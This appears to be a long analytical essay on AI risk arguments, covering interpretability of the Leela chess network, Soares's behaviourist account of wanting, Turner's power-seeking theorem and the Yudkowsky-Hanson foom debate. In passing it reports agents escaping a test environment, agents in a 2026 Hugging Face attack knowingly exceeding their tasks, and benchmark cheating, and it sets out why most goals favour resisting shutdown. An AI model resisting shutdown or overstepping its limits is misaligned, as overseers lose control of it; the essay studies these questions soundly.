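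Narayanan and Kapoor can answer by distinguishing skill from power. As quoted in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they define power as the ability to modify one's environment and expect people to let an AI make important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less critical ones. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that many limits on an AI's power are, and should be, outside the system. An AI therefore couldn't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a company's rule that a person must approve every payment doesn't weaken when the AI gets better at chess or mathematics.

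This is the strongest part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case, because it doesn't depend on human performance being close to any limit. But people have to build and maintain external limits, and these can fail, as when OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment. A good record in less critical work is also weaker protection than it sounds. KataGo played excellently for years before its users learned that it had a fatal weakness. The reply points out that people already let AI answer their messages and that armed forces use it widely, which suggests that many users won't wait for the careful progression that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

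### Is planning necessary?

Other optimists concentrate on how AI systems choose their actions. A bare version of their argument runs:

1. To pursue goals in the open world, a system needs a world model and the ability to plan with it.
2. Language models produce one word after another and have neither.
3. Language models therefore can't pursue goals in the open world, and dangerous agents would require a different kind of system.

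Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is the best-known advocate of views like these. He has long argued that machines need world models and planning to reach human-level intelligence, and that larger language models won't reach it.

Search-free chess is a problem for the first premise because chess used to be the standard example of a task that required planning. Anyone who thinks other tasks require planning has to explain why chess is an exception.

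An optimist can reasonably explain why the chess network plays well without search. It has a nearly full view of the state, the rules are fixed, and it learned from a teacher that did search. Few open-world tasks offer anything similar. But if games are too unlike the world to show that planning is unnecessary there, the optimist can't use the chess network to show that skilled agents will be harmless either.

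The theorem by Richens and colleagues supports part of the first premise, but it also implies that success at many varied goals is evidence of a world model, whatever the system's design. We would then have to judge whether language models have a world model by what they can do, rather than by the fact that they produce one word at a time.

All of this assumes that a network does not look ahead without a separate search program. Researchers have tested this assumption by examining the internal computations of Leela, a chess network.

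### Future moves inside Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's policy network without search. The network is a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate set of internal numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can ask where on the board it stores a piece of information.

The researchers began with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess. They discarded the puzzles that Leela failed, along with those that a weaker network could solve, which might need only simple rules of thumb. About 22,500 remained. In one, White moves a knight to the square g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. The rook move is the third, counting each player's turn separately. If Leela looks ahead, it should represent the rook's arrival on h4 while still choosing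 the knight move.

To test this, the researchers made a slightly altered copy of each position, for example by removing one piece, so that the right move changed. They ran the network on both versions. Then they reran it on the original, replacing the activations of a single square in a single layer with those from the altered version. If the probability of the original position's right move fell sharply, the activations they replaced must have contained information the network needed.

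The researchers measured the fall in log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the correct move. In the tenth layer, replacing the activations of the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, equivalent to *p* falling from 50% to 13%. For comparison, replacing the activations of the most sensitive square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the squares where the first and third moves land, lowered the log odds by only 0.55, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

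One attention head in the twelfth layer also seems to carry the information back from the landing square of the third move to that of the first, and a single number controls how much passes between them. Setting this number to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to lower a 50% probability to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero together had much less effect.

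Other heads follow the moves of particular types of piece, such as knights or rooks. In puzzles that continued beyond the third move, the researchers identified the type of piece that makes that move and blocked its heads from passing on information from the square where it lands. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other types of piece had little effect, which suggests that the network was using the heads for the moving piece to work out what it would do after landing.

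Finally, the researchers trained a *probe*, a small program for reading information out of the activations. It identified the landing square of the third move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random parameters, so the probe itself was not solving the puzzles.

The experiments that changed the network are stronger evidence than the probe, because a probe can find information that doesn't affect the network's choice of move. In an interview, *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (Filan, 2024), Jenner said that subtracting what the probe had found often damaged the network's play, but acknowledged that random changes could do as much damage. He described the effects of the other experiments as large but inconsistent, and some puzzles showed almost no effect even after all the filtering. The effects were also weaker in puzzles where the opponent's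 reply lands on a different square from the first move, and the filtering had made such puzzles rarer.

### Planning or familiar patterns?

The original experiments followed one line of play up to the third move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended them to the fifth and seventh moves. The seventh move is the player's fourth, counting the one it is about to make. A probe could still find information about the seventh move, but with low accuracy, so that move is probably near the limit of what the network can represent.

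Cruz also looked for signs that Leela compares alternatives, using 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good first moves. When he disrupted the activations for the later part of one line, the network often became more likely to choose the first move of the other. Jenner had seen something similar in a few puzzles with two routes to checkmate. Blocking one route left Leela's estimate of its winning chances high, while blocking both lowered it sharply. Jenner described this to Filan as a brief trial rather than a finished experiment. These results suggest that the network does more than follow a single line, though they fall far short of showing the systematic search that a chess engine runs.

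Sceptics have a simpler explanation. Leela may have learned a huge number of patterns that each span several moves. For example, a certain arrangement of knight, pawn and rook often leads to mate if the rook can reach a particular square. A network that had learned this pattern would depend on information about that square, so damaging the information would spoil its choice of move even if it did not look ahead.

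One critic tested this idea on 1,895 composed chess problems, each with only one winning first move. Leela did better on longer mates, which a player who calculates should find harder. Even when it chose the right first move in a mating problem, its estimated chance of winning was only about 40%, much lower than a player who had seen the checkmate would give. When it chose wrongly, the estimate was about 30%.

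These results make it unlikely that Leela usually calculates a combination to the end. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim by Jenner and colleagues, who selected puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. The composed problems may be so difficult that Leela often finds a natural-looking first move without seeing why it wins. Both sides can agree that most of Leela's strength comes from stored patterns.

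Cruz accepts that his experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. But he found that the same attention head responds to the same relationship between squares whether it occurs at the third, fifth or seventh move, which suggests something more general than a list of memorized cases. He proposes testing networks on chess with slightly different rules, where a general method should still work and memorized patterns should often fail.

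A network that had learned a general way of working out consequences might carry it over to situations unlike its training. If its foresight instead consists of learned patterns, it will be reliable only where those patterns are familiar, which is a much smaller advantage in an open-world task. Either way, Leela has some foresight even without a search program, since information about future moves affects what it plays in difficult positions.

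### A solution found and then discarded

A network may also look ahead internally without acting on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* works out which move Leela would play at each layer if the later layers added nothing. In thousands of puzzles, the right move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. The researchers call these "forgotten puzzles", and nearly half of them end in checkmate.

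The look-ahead still seemed to work in these positions. The probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved, and cutting the connection between the landing squares had a similar effect in both groups. But the style of play changed. Of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles in one set, 87.3% required a sacrifice, and in 68.3% Leela played a quiet move instead. The last layers gave more weight to protecting the king and avoiding the opponent's threats, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions.

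To test whether this caution caused the mistakes, the researchers adjusted the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjustment produced 519 new solutions and 129 new failures. The improvement shows that caution was a major cause, although the researchers don't know exactly how the network implements it.

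This gives some reason for optimism, because a habit learned in training overrode what the network had calculated. But the habit was to play safe chess, which has no connection with avoiding harm. The finding also makes tests based only on behaviour less reassuring. Leela's moves in these puzzles suggested that it couldn't find the solutions, but a small change to its activations was enough to make it play most of them. The paper also describes similar effects in language models, where a correct answer sometimes appears in the middle layers and disappears before the output.

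### Agents that reason before they act

The evidence from Leela concerns a network that runs once before each move. The leading agents of 2026 write out their reasoning, often at length, before each action. They can propose a plan, work through its consequences, reject it and try another, which is a kind of search even if no separate program carries it out. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* refers to a comparison by the AI researcher François Chollet, in which a reasoning model's network guides a search through possible chains of thought, as Leela's network can guide a search through moves.

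A reasoning model can also spend more computation on a harder problem, whereas Leela's policy network uses the same amount for every position. So search-free chess is a poor model of these agents for optimists and pessimists alike. It can't show that the agents lack foresight, and they may not share its weaknesses, such as drifting between winning plans.

GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games and planned its moves from them, which weakens the argument from missing planning. It is no longer plausible that systems based on language models cannot form a world model or a plan at all. An optimist can still argue that their models and plans are too poor for the open world, and the research agents that kept pursuing weak hypotheses are evidence for that. But this weakness may disappear as agents improve, whereas the original argument was for a limit that would hold until someone built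 a different kind of system.

Written reasoning may not contain all of an agent's planning, either. In ARC Prize's tests, Astra did almost as well with its reasoning effort set to "none". If it planned its moves in those games, much of the planning may have happened inside the network, as in Leela. Jenner told Filan he would like to see similar experiments on language models, but he expects them to be much harder because chess is simple enough to give unusually clean results. He also suspects that planning in a language model may look quite different.

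## The argument from game play to danger

Pessimists also draw on game-playing programs. Some cite chess programs that play without search as proof that a system can pursue outcomes without a planner, and others describe a chess engine as a simple example of a machine that acts as if it wanted something. A theorem illustrated with the video game *Pac-Man* suggests that most goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. Pessimists have also cited how quickly a program mastered Go as evidence that AI could advance very suddenly.

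### One counterexample

The optimists' argument from missing planning assumes that no system can pursue outcomes effectively without an explicit planner. If an explicit planner means a separate search program, DeepMind's chess network is a counterexample. It steers games towards checkmate against opponents trying to prevent it, and it uses search only in positions that are already won.

A thermostat is a simpler counterexample, since it keeps a house between 70 and 74°F in many kinds of weather without predicting anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point this out in *The Road to Wanting*, in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Chess is the more impressive case because the outcome is hard to reach and an opponent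 resists it.

One case can refute a claim about all systems, but it can't show how common the exceptions are. If there are a hundred kinds of difficult task outside games, the chess result is compatible with search-free networks mastering one of them or ninety. Chess was also an unusually favourable case because the network had a strong engine as its teacher. Search-free networks have also succeeded in Stratego, Generals.io and drone racing, but in all three a network could train in a simulator.

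An optimist can also fall back on the narrower claim that pursuing difficult outcomes may require some kind of look-ahead, since Leela shows signs of doing it internally. This claim is much less reassuring, because it means training can produce the required look-ahead without anyone building a planner.

Yudkowsky has long argued that people define the pursuit of outcomes too narrowly. In a 2021 conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he complained that others recognize "consequentialism", by which he roughly means choosing actions for where they lead, only when someone reasons about consequences in words. Ngo replied that evolution had shaped human consequentialism for a particular environment. He thought it worked in new ones only because people can reflect on it or because the environments are similar. Yudkowsky answered that the underlying pattern is simple, and that simple patterns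 can generalize even between weakly similar environments. The chess network can't settle this disagreement because it has no way to show skill at anything but chess.

The systems Yudkowsky and Soares fear most would plan, so their argument doesn't require dangerous agents to be search-free. *The Road to Wanting* compares a driver who has memorized a list of turns with one who has learned the street map and can plot new routes. The second driver copes much better with an unfamiliar destination. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to favour world models and planning for the same reason, a little at a time. In their view, search-free chess still removes one reason to be confident that today's systems are safe.

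### Wanting as a pattern of behaviour

In 2023 many people observed that language models did not seem to want anything, and took this as good news. Soares, in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense*, replied that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and that these were more or less the same fact. His reasoning runs:

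1. A long task in the real world keeps producing obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. An agent reliably finishes such a task only if it returns to its target after each obstacle.
3. An agent that does this behaves as if it wants the target.

He makes no claim about feelings or any other internal state. He writes that nobody would say a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in. Chess is a milder example, since the ability that lets a program win however its opponent moves also lets it steer the board into checkmate from many different positions.

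The 2025 book uses chess in the same way. Lawfare, discussing the book, explains that future AI systems could have goals in the mundane sense that they behave as if they want something, as a chess engine behaves as if it wants to win. Stockfish, for example, defends its pieces and lays traps. *Resources for Chapter 3*, also from the book's supplement, defines wanting as reliably steering the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting to changes. *The Road to Wanting* warns against confusing a machine's goals with those of its makers. For example, IBM's engineers wanted fame and promotions, but Deep Blue only steered the chess game.

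*Computers Don't Want* (2025), a theoretical computer scientist's response to the book, objects that a computer merely follows instructions, so its goal-like behaviour is a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency. But the behaviourist definition doesn't require independent agency. If a program reliably empties bank accounts despite the banks' defences, the customers lose their money whether or not the program has desires. Commenters under the post also asked whether human brains do anything other than compute, since humans evidently have goals.

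A harder objection to answer is that a chess program does nothing if someone tips over the board or refuses to carry out its moves. Critics of Soares argue that if the program wants to win, then knowing that a system wants something, in his sense, doesn't help us predict how it will behave in the world, and if the program doesn't want to win, then a system can make excellent long-term plans without wanting anything.

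The best answer is that wanting, on this definition, comes in degrees and depends on which obstacles one considers. It could be measured roughly as

*W* = (obstacles after which the system still reaches its target) / (all obstacles tested)

*W* is close to 1 for a strong chess network when the obstacles are a beginner's moves. If someone secretly takes one of its knights between turns, the network still plays sensibly, because it treats every position as a new problem, but it does nothing to prevent another theft. *W* is 0 if someone tips over the board or cuts the power.

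This answer accepts the first half of the dilemma, that the chess network wants to win only within the game. Its play is therefore no guide to how any system will behave outside the game. Both sides should be able to agree that chess helps to explain what Soares means by wanting but is not evidence that open-world agents will want things in that sense. The post *Chess bots do not have goals* rejects even the claim that a chess network wants to win within the game. Its author suspected that Yudkowsky and many others think a chess bot would become dangerous with enough optimization. A MIRI employee replied that they had never heard anyone express this belief.

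### When the obstacle is a person

Soares's case about open-world agents must be judged by its own premises. The first part is almost true by definition, as he says. If wanting means overcoming many kinds of obstacle, and long tasks contain many kinds of obstacle, then an agent that succeeds at long tasks wants things in that sense.

He then adds two claims that are not true by definition. The first is that an agent may pursue a different target from the one its developers trained it for. Humans evolved under selection for having descendants, but they developed separate desires for food, warmth and friends, and they went on to invent birth control. CoinRun agents that ran past the coin are a small-scale example of this mismatch. The second is that an agent good at removing obstacles will treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

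The argument depends mainly on the second claim, which doesn't follow from competence alone. A shop's agent could learn to find a new supplier when the old one fails, and to repair its own broken code, and still stop whenever the owner tells it to. Its *W* would be high for the first two obstacles and zero for the owner's instruction to stop. That outcome depends on whether training separates obstacles the agent should overcome from limits it should respect.

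A critical review under Soares's post lists several ways to avoid his conclusion. An agent could want to act with integrity as well as to finish its task, and could put integrity first when the two conflict. Developers might build an agent whose persistence never extends to turning against them. People could also stay involved in the work, so that no AI pursues long-term goals on its own. The reviewer considers all of these difficult but possible in principle, and complains that Soares doesn't discuss them.

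Yudkowsky and Soares are also less categorical elsewhere. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, the link they draw between ability and wanting depends on how hard the task is. They ask whether an AI could cure Alzheimer's disease without a strong tendency to persist, and answer "Possibly", since a few simple drug discoveries might be enough. They think this is less likely for cancer, and they expect a cure for ageing to require a dogged and strategic AI.

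Agents have since become much better at long tasks and, as Soares predicted, more persistent. Yudkowsky and Soares cite an early case in which OpenAI's o1 was unexpectedly persistent in a computer-security exercise, although its developers had trained it to solve puzzles in general, not to hack. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a far more serious example of agents pushing past limits.

Evidence about whether agents follow explicit limits is more mixed. In CheatBench, a plain reminder to work honestly almost eliminated cheating by GPT-6 Astra but didn't help with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were going beyond their assigned tasks.

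### Most goals favour staying on

Soares assumes that shutdown would interfere with almost any target. Some critics think such fears project human instincts onto AI. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that tales of AI with a will to survive and commandeer resources reveal more about people than about language models. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied the question without assuming any instincts. They took a decision process with no reward, considered every reward function that could be added, and asked what a perfect agent would do under each.

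The agent values future rewards according to a *discount rate* γ between 0 and 1, so a reward *t* steps away counts for γ*ᵗ* of its value. As γ approaches 1, the agent's long-run average reward outweighs everything else, so the states it ends up in matter most.

Suppose an agent can either allow a shutdown, which puts it in the state Off permanently, or stay on and settle permanently in state A or state B. Its long-run reward is the reward of the state it ends up in. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to the three states. The last column of the table shows a careless agent that picks the best state 70% of the time and the second-best 30% of the time.

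| Rank of Off among the three states | Number of arrangements | Perfect agent | Careless agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| best | 2 | allows shutdown | stays on 30% of the time |
| second | 2 | stays on | stays on 70% of the time |
| worst | 2 | stays on | always stays on |

The perfect agent stays on in four of the six arrangements. If it could settle in *n* states besides Off, it would stay on in *n*/(*n* + 1) of the arrangements, or 99.9% of them when *n* is 1,000.

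If a reward function makes Off the best state, swapping the rewards of Off and A gives a reward function that makes A the best. Off therefore can't be best more often than A, and B is best in some of the remaining cases. Turner and colleagues' proof extends this reasoning to any case where the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another, plus something extra. "Most reward functions" means most of the ways to rearrange any given set of rewards among the states.

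They define the *power* of a state as how well a perfect agent could do from there, averaged over reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\* is the total discounted reward under the best policy, and E is the average. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for starting in *s*, which the agent didn't choose. The factor in front turns the total into a reward per step. If the reward of each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, Off has a power of ½, because the agent must accept whatever reward Off has. A state from which the agent can choose between two places to settle has a power of ⅔, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

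Turner and colleagues apply the theorem to a moment in *Pac-Man* when moving left would kill the player. The game would then stay in a "game over" state forever, while the other directions leave thousands of long-run possibilities open. For most reward functions, an agent that maximizes its average reward therefore doesn't go left. Few of these functions resemble the game's normal score. One might reward the player for sitting in a particular corner, which also requires staying alive.

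The same mathematics can favour behaviour that people like. In a room with a vase, the best policies tend not to break it immediately, because a broken vase leaves fewer options.

### What the theorem assumes

An action can be optimal for most reward functions even if it gives an agent less power than another action would. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a small environment where one action leads to a power of ¾ and another to ⅔, but the second is optimal for two thirds of the reward functions. This can happen because power measures how well an agent can do on average, so a large advantage on a few reward functions can outweigh small disadvantages on the rest. Suppose an agent might have any of three goals. One action lets it achieve 100% of the first goal and 40% of each of the others, while another lets it achieve 50% of any of the three. The first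 action gives more power because its average is 60%, but the second is better for two of the three goals.

Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They acknowledge that they don't yet understand when power-seeking would disempower anyone else. An agent can gain options for itself without reducing the options other people have.

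The argument can also hold for imperfect agents. The careless agent in the table is also more likely to stay on than to allow shutdown in four of the six arrangements. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the argument to many other ways of making decisions, and to agents that don't see the full state. They require only that a decision procedure be *retargetable*, meaning that changing some setting, such as the reward, can redirect it to a different outcome. If far more outcomes require staying on than allow shutdown, most settings lead to staying on. The condition excludes a program that shuts down at midnight whatever its settings.

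Neural network training methods are retargetable in this sense, because developers can train the same network for many different things. Other assumptions fit real systems less well.

| Assumption in the original theorem | Search-free chess network | Open-world agent |
|---|---|---|
| finite states and fixed transition probabilities | yes | only as a rough approximation |
| full view of the state | nearly | no |
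| a perfect policy for the reward | no | no |
| average reward over unlimited time (for the shutdown result) | no, games end | usually not, tasks end |
| the agent can affect whether it is shut down | no | sometimes |
| every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally | no | no |

(Another result in the paper drops the assumption of unlimited time, but it needs a closer match between the agent's options that real environments seldom provide.)

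The last row matters most for predicting what real agents will do. Counting rearrangements treats sensible and bizarre rewards as equally likely, but developers don't choose rewards at random. They could, for example, give an agent its highest reward for finishing a job and then accepting shutdown. Turner and colleagues recognize this, but add that it may be hard to specify a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That worry is reasonable, but their theorem doesn't show how hard it would be.

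Turner later criticized this way of thinking about trained systems. His main objection was that a reward function isn't the goal of the network it trains. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, which can produce a network that pursues something else or has no single goal. If so, counting reward functions isn't the same as counting the agents that training would produce. He has also cautioned against citing theorems about optimal policies as evidence about real ones.

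The theorem is still an answer to the objection that people are projecting human instincts onto machines. An agent with no survival instinct and a randomly chosen goal would usually have a reason to avoid shutdown, because being off rules out most outcomes. How likely a developer is to produce an agent that acts on this reason is an empirical question, and the table lists several reasons not to read the theorem's "most" as a probability.

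### Three days of Go

The remaining argument concerns how quickly danger might arrive. In 2008 Yudkowsky began a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", their term for a rapid increase in one AI system's intelligence as it improves itself. Yudkowsky thought a single system could surpass the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. Hanson expected AI to advance through many systems and firms that exchange what they learn, so no single project would get far ahead.

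DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero revived the debate in 2017. The program learned Go from the rules alone and surpassed the best humans after three days of playing against itself. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted it as evidence for his side. Accumulated human knowledge was supposed to prevent sudden gains, he argued, but DeepMind had discarded centuries of Go expertise and ended up with a stronger program. Hanson had expected a market of specialized components to contribute to such progress, but one laboratory had succeeded with a simple design. Within two years, Go programs had gone from never having beaten a professional to far surpassing the best humans, without any AI improving itself.

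Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. He answered that humans had the same rules and board but still took centuries to learn what the program learned in three days. He also conceded that AlphaGo Zero was clearly not a general AI.

Hanson answered that computer science already had many simple, general tools with superhuman performance on specific jobs. Computers sort lists and fit lines to data far better than people do, yet nobody regards either as a step towards a machine that can do everything. In his experience, most real software problems require complicated combinations of tools, and the hard part is managing that complexity. AlphaGo Zero added one excellent tool. It would support a sudden leap only if it were the last tool anyone needed, and he saw no sign of that.

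The program searched before every move, and its network learned from the results of those searches, although Yudkowsky's description of a single network "that selects moves" could give the impression that it didn't search. DeepMind rated a version trained for 40 days at 5,185 with search and 3,055 for its network alone. Without search, it was slightly weaker than the AlphaGo version that had beaten the European champion in 2015 (3,144, with search). So the most impressive part of the achievement depended on search that could try out moves exactly and with very little computation. This doesn't affect Yudkowsky's point about speed, but it strengthens the objection that fast progress in Go may not carry over to tasks without a simulator.

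### How far should one result move an observer?

Both men could agree on every fact about AlphaGo Zero and still disagree about its importance. What matters is how much more likely the result was if sudden, broad gains are coming than if they aren't. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × Pr(result | sudden gains) / Pr(result | gradual gains)

Suppose an observer initially gives sudden gains a 20% chance, which is odds of 1 to 4. (All the numbers here are invented.)

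| Pr(result), if gains will be sudden | Pr(result), if gains will be gradual | Ratio | New probability of sudden gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 6 | 60% |
| 15% | 10% | 1.5 | 27% |
| 40% | 40% | 1 | 20% |

The first row suits a reader who thinks gradual progress should have made such a result very unlikely. Hanson's position is close to the last row, because he expects excellent narrow tools to appear occasionally whichever view is right.

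Yudkowsky's own account points towards the middle row. He writes that he wouldn't have predicted AlphaGo and that he lost money betting against the speed of its progress, so his view at the time didn't make the result very likely either. A result favours the view that gave it the higher probability, but only by the ratio of the two probabilities, and that ratio may be close to 1 when both are small.

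AlphaZero soon mastered chess and shogi with nearly the same method, but counting these results separately from Go would exaggerate the effect. If each of the three games multiplied the odds by 1.5, the observer would end up at 46%. But anyone who has seen the method work in Go should expect it to work in similar games on either view, so the later successes add very little beyond showing that the method wasn't specific to Go. Evidence about broad ability has to come from tasks that differ from board games in ways that matter, for example by lacking exact rules or a simulator.

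A ratio of around 1.5 seems reasonable for 2017. Hanson was right that the program revealed little about general ability. But he seems to have gone too far in treating it as just one more tool. The program replaced much hand-built, specialized machinery with one simple method, and his view gave less reason to expect that.

### What happened after 2017

Both sides were partly right. Broad ability did arrive, but it came from language models trained on enormous amounts of human writing rather than through self-play, as AlphaGo Zero's results had suggested it might.

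Hanson had expected powerful AI to need a vast store of knowledge, and language models got theirs from people instead of rediscovering it through self-play. Go programs could do without human knowledge because they had the rules and a simulator, but nothing comparable could replace human knowledge of medicine or law. Yudkowsky could point out that a simple, general design absorbed this knowledge without the many complicated parts Hanson thought necessary. In 2017, Yudkowsky had asked people to watch for evidence that AI could quickly absorb what humans had learned over centuries, and language models provided it within a few years. Hanson had also estimated in 2017 that, at past rates, human-level AI might take centuries, which now looks far too slow.

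*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the debate, compares specific predictions made between 2008 and 2013 with what had happened about 15 years after the debate began.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Better prediction, according to the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | no | yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which will come first, AI or computer copies of human brains? | AI | brain copies, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
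| Can different AI systems easily share what they have learned? | no | yes | Hanson |
| Will improvements in one project help others? | seldom | yes | Hanson |
| What matters more for progress? | better algorithms | knowledge and computing power | Hanson |

The review concludes that Hanson did a little better overall, though it allows for anything from a tie to a clear win for him. A simple count of the rows would be misleading, because the last three are the most relevant to sudden gains, and they favour Hanson. Rivals can catch up if improvements spread easily between projects, and if progress depends on computing power, a system can't become vastly more capable overnight without obtaining more hardware. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's, but the developers of language models have needed far more computing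 power than that.

Yudkowsky accepts part of this. In the 2021 conversation, he says he focused on self-improvement as the interesting way for AI to advance and missed how far it could get in "a more boring way", by applying huge amounts of computing power to a general method. He regards this as both his own mistake and a failure of Hanson's objections to fast progress. He also maintains that self-improvement was never meant to explain how AI would reach human level, only how it would go far beyond it.

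Later, developers returned to something closer to AlphaGo Zero's method by using reinforcement learning on tasks that could be checked automatically, though the systems first learned from people, as AlphaStar had. Progress since then, as measured by METR's time horizons, has been much faster than Hanson's estimate implied. But it has been steady over years, and no single system has pulled far ahead of the rest of the world in weeks.

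The self-improvement part of the debate is still open, because neither AlphaGo Zero nor the early language models did AI research. AI agents now do some of this research, though OpenAI's automated research intern still depends heavily on people. If agents no longer depend on people, how fast they improve their successors will be much better evidence about sudden gains than how fast a program learned Go.
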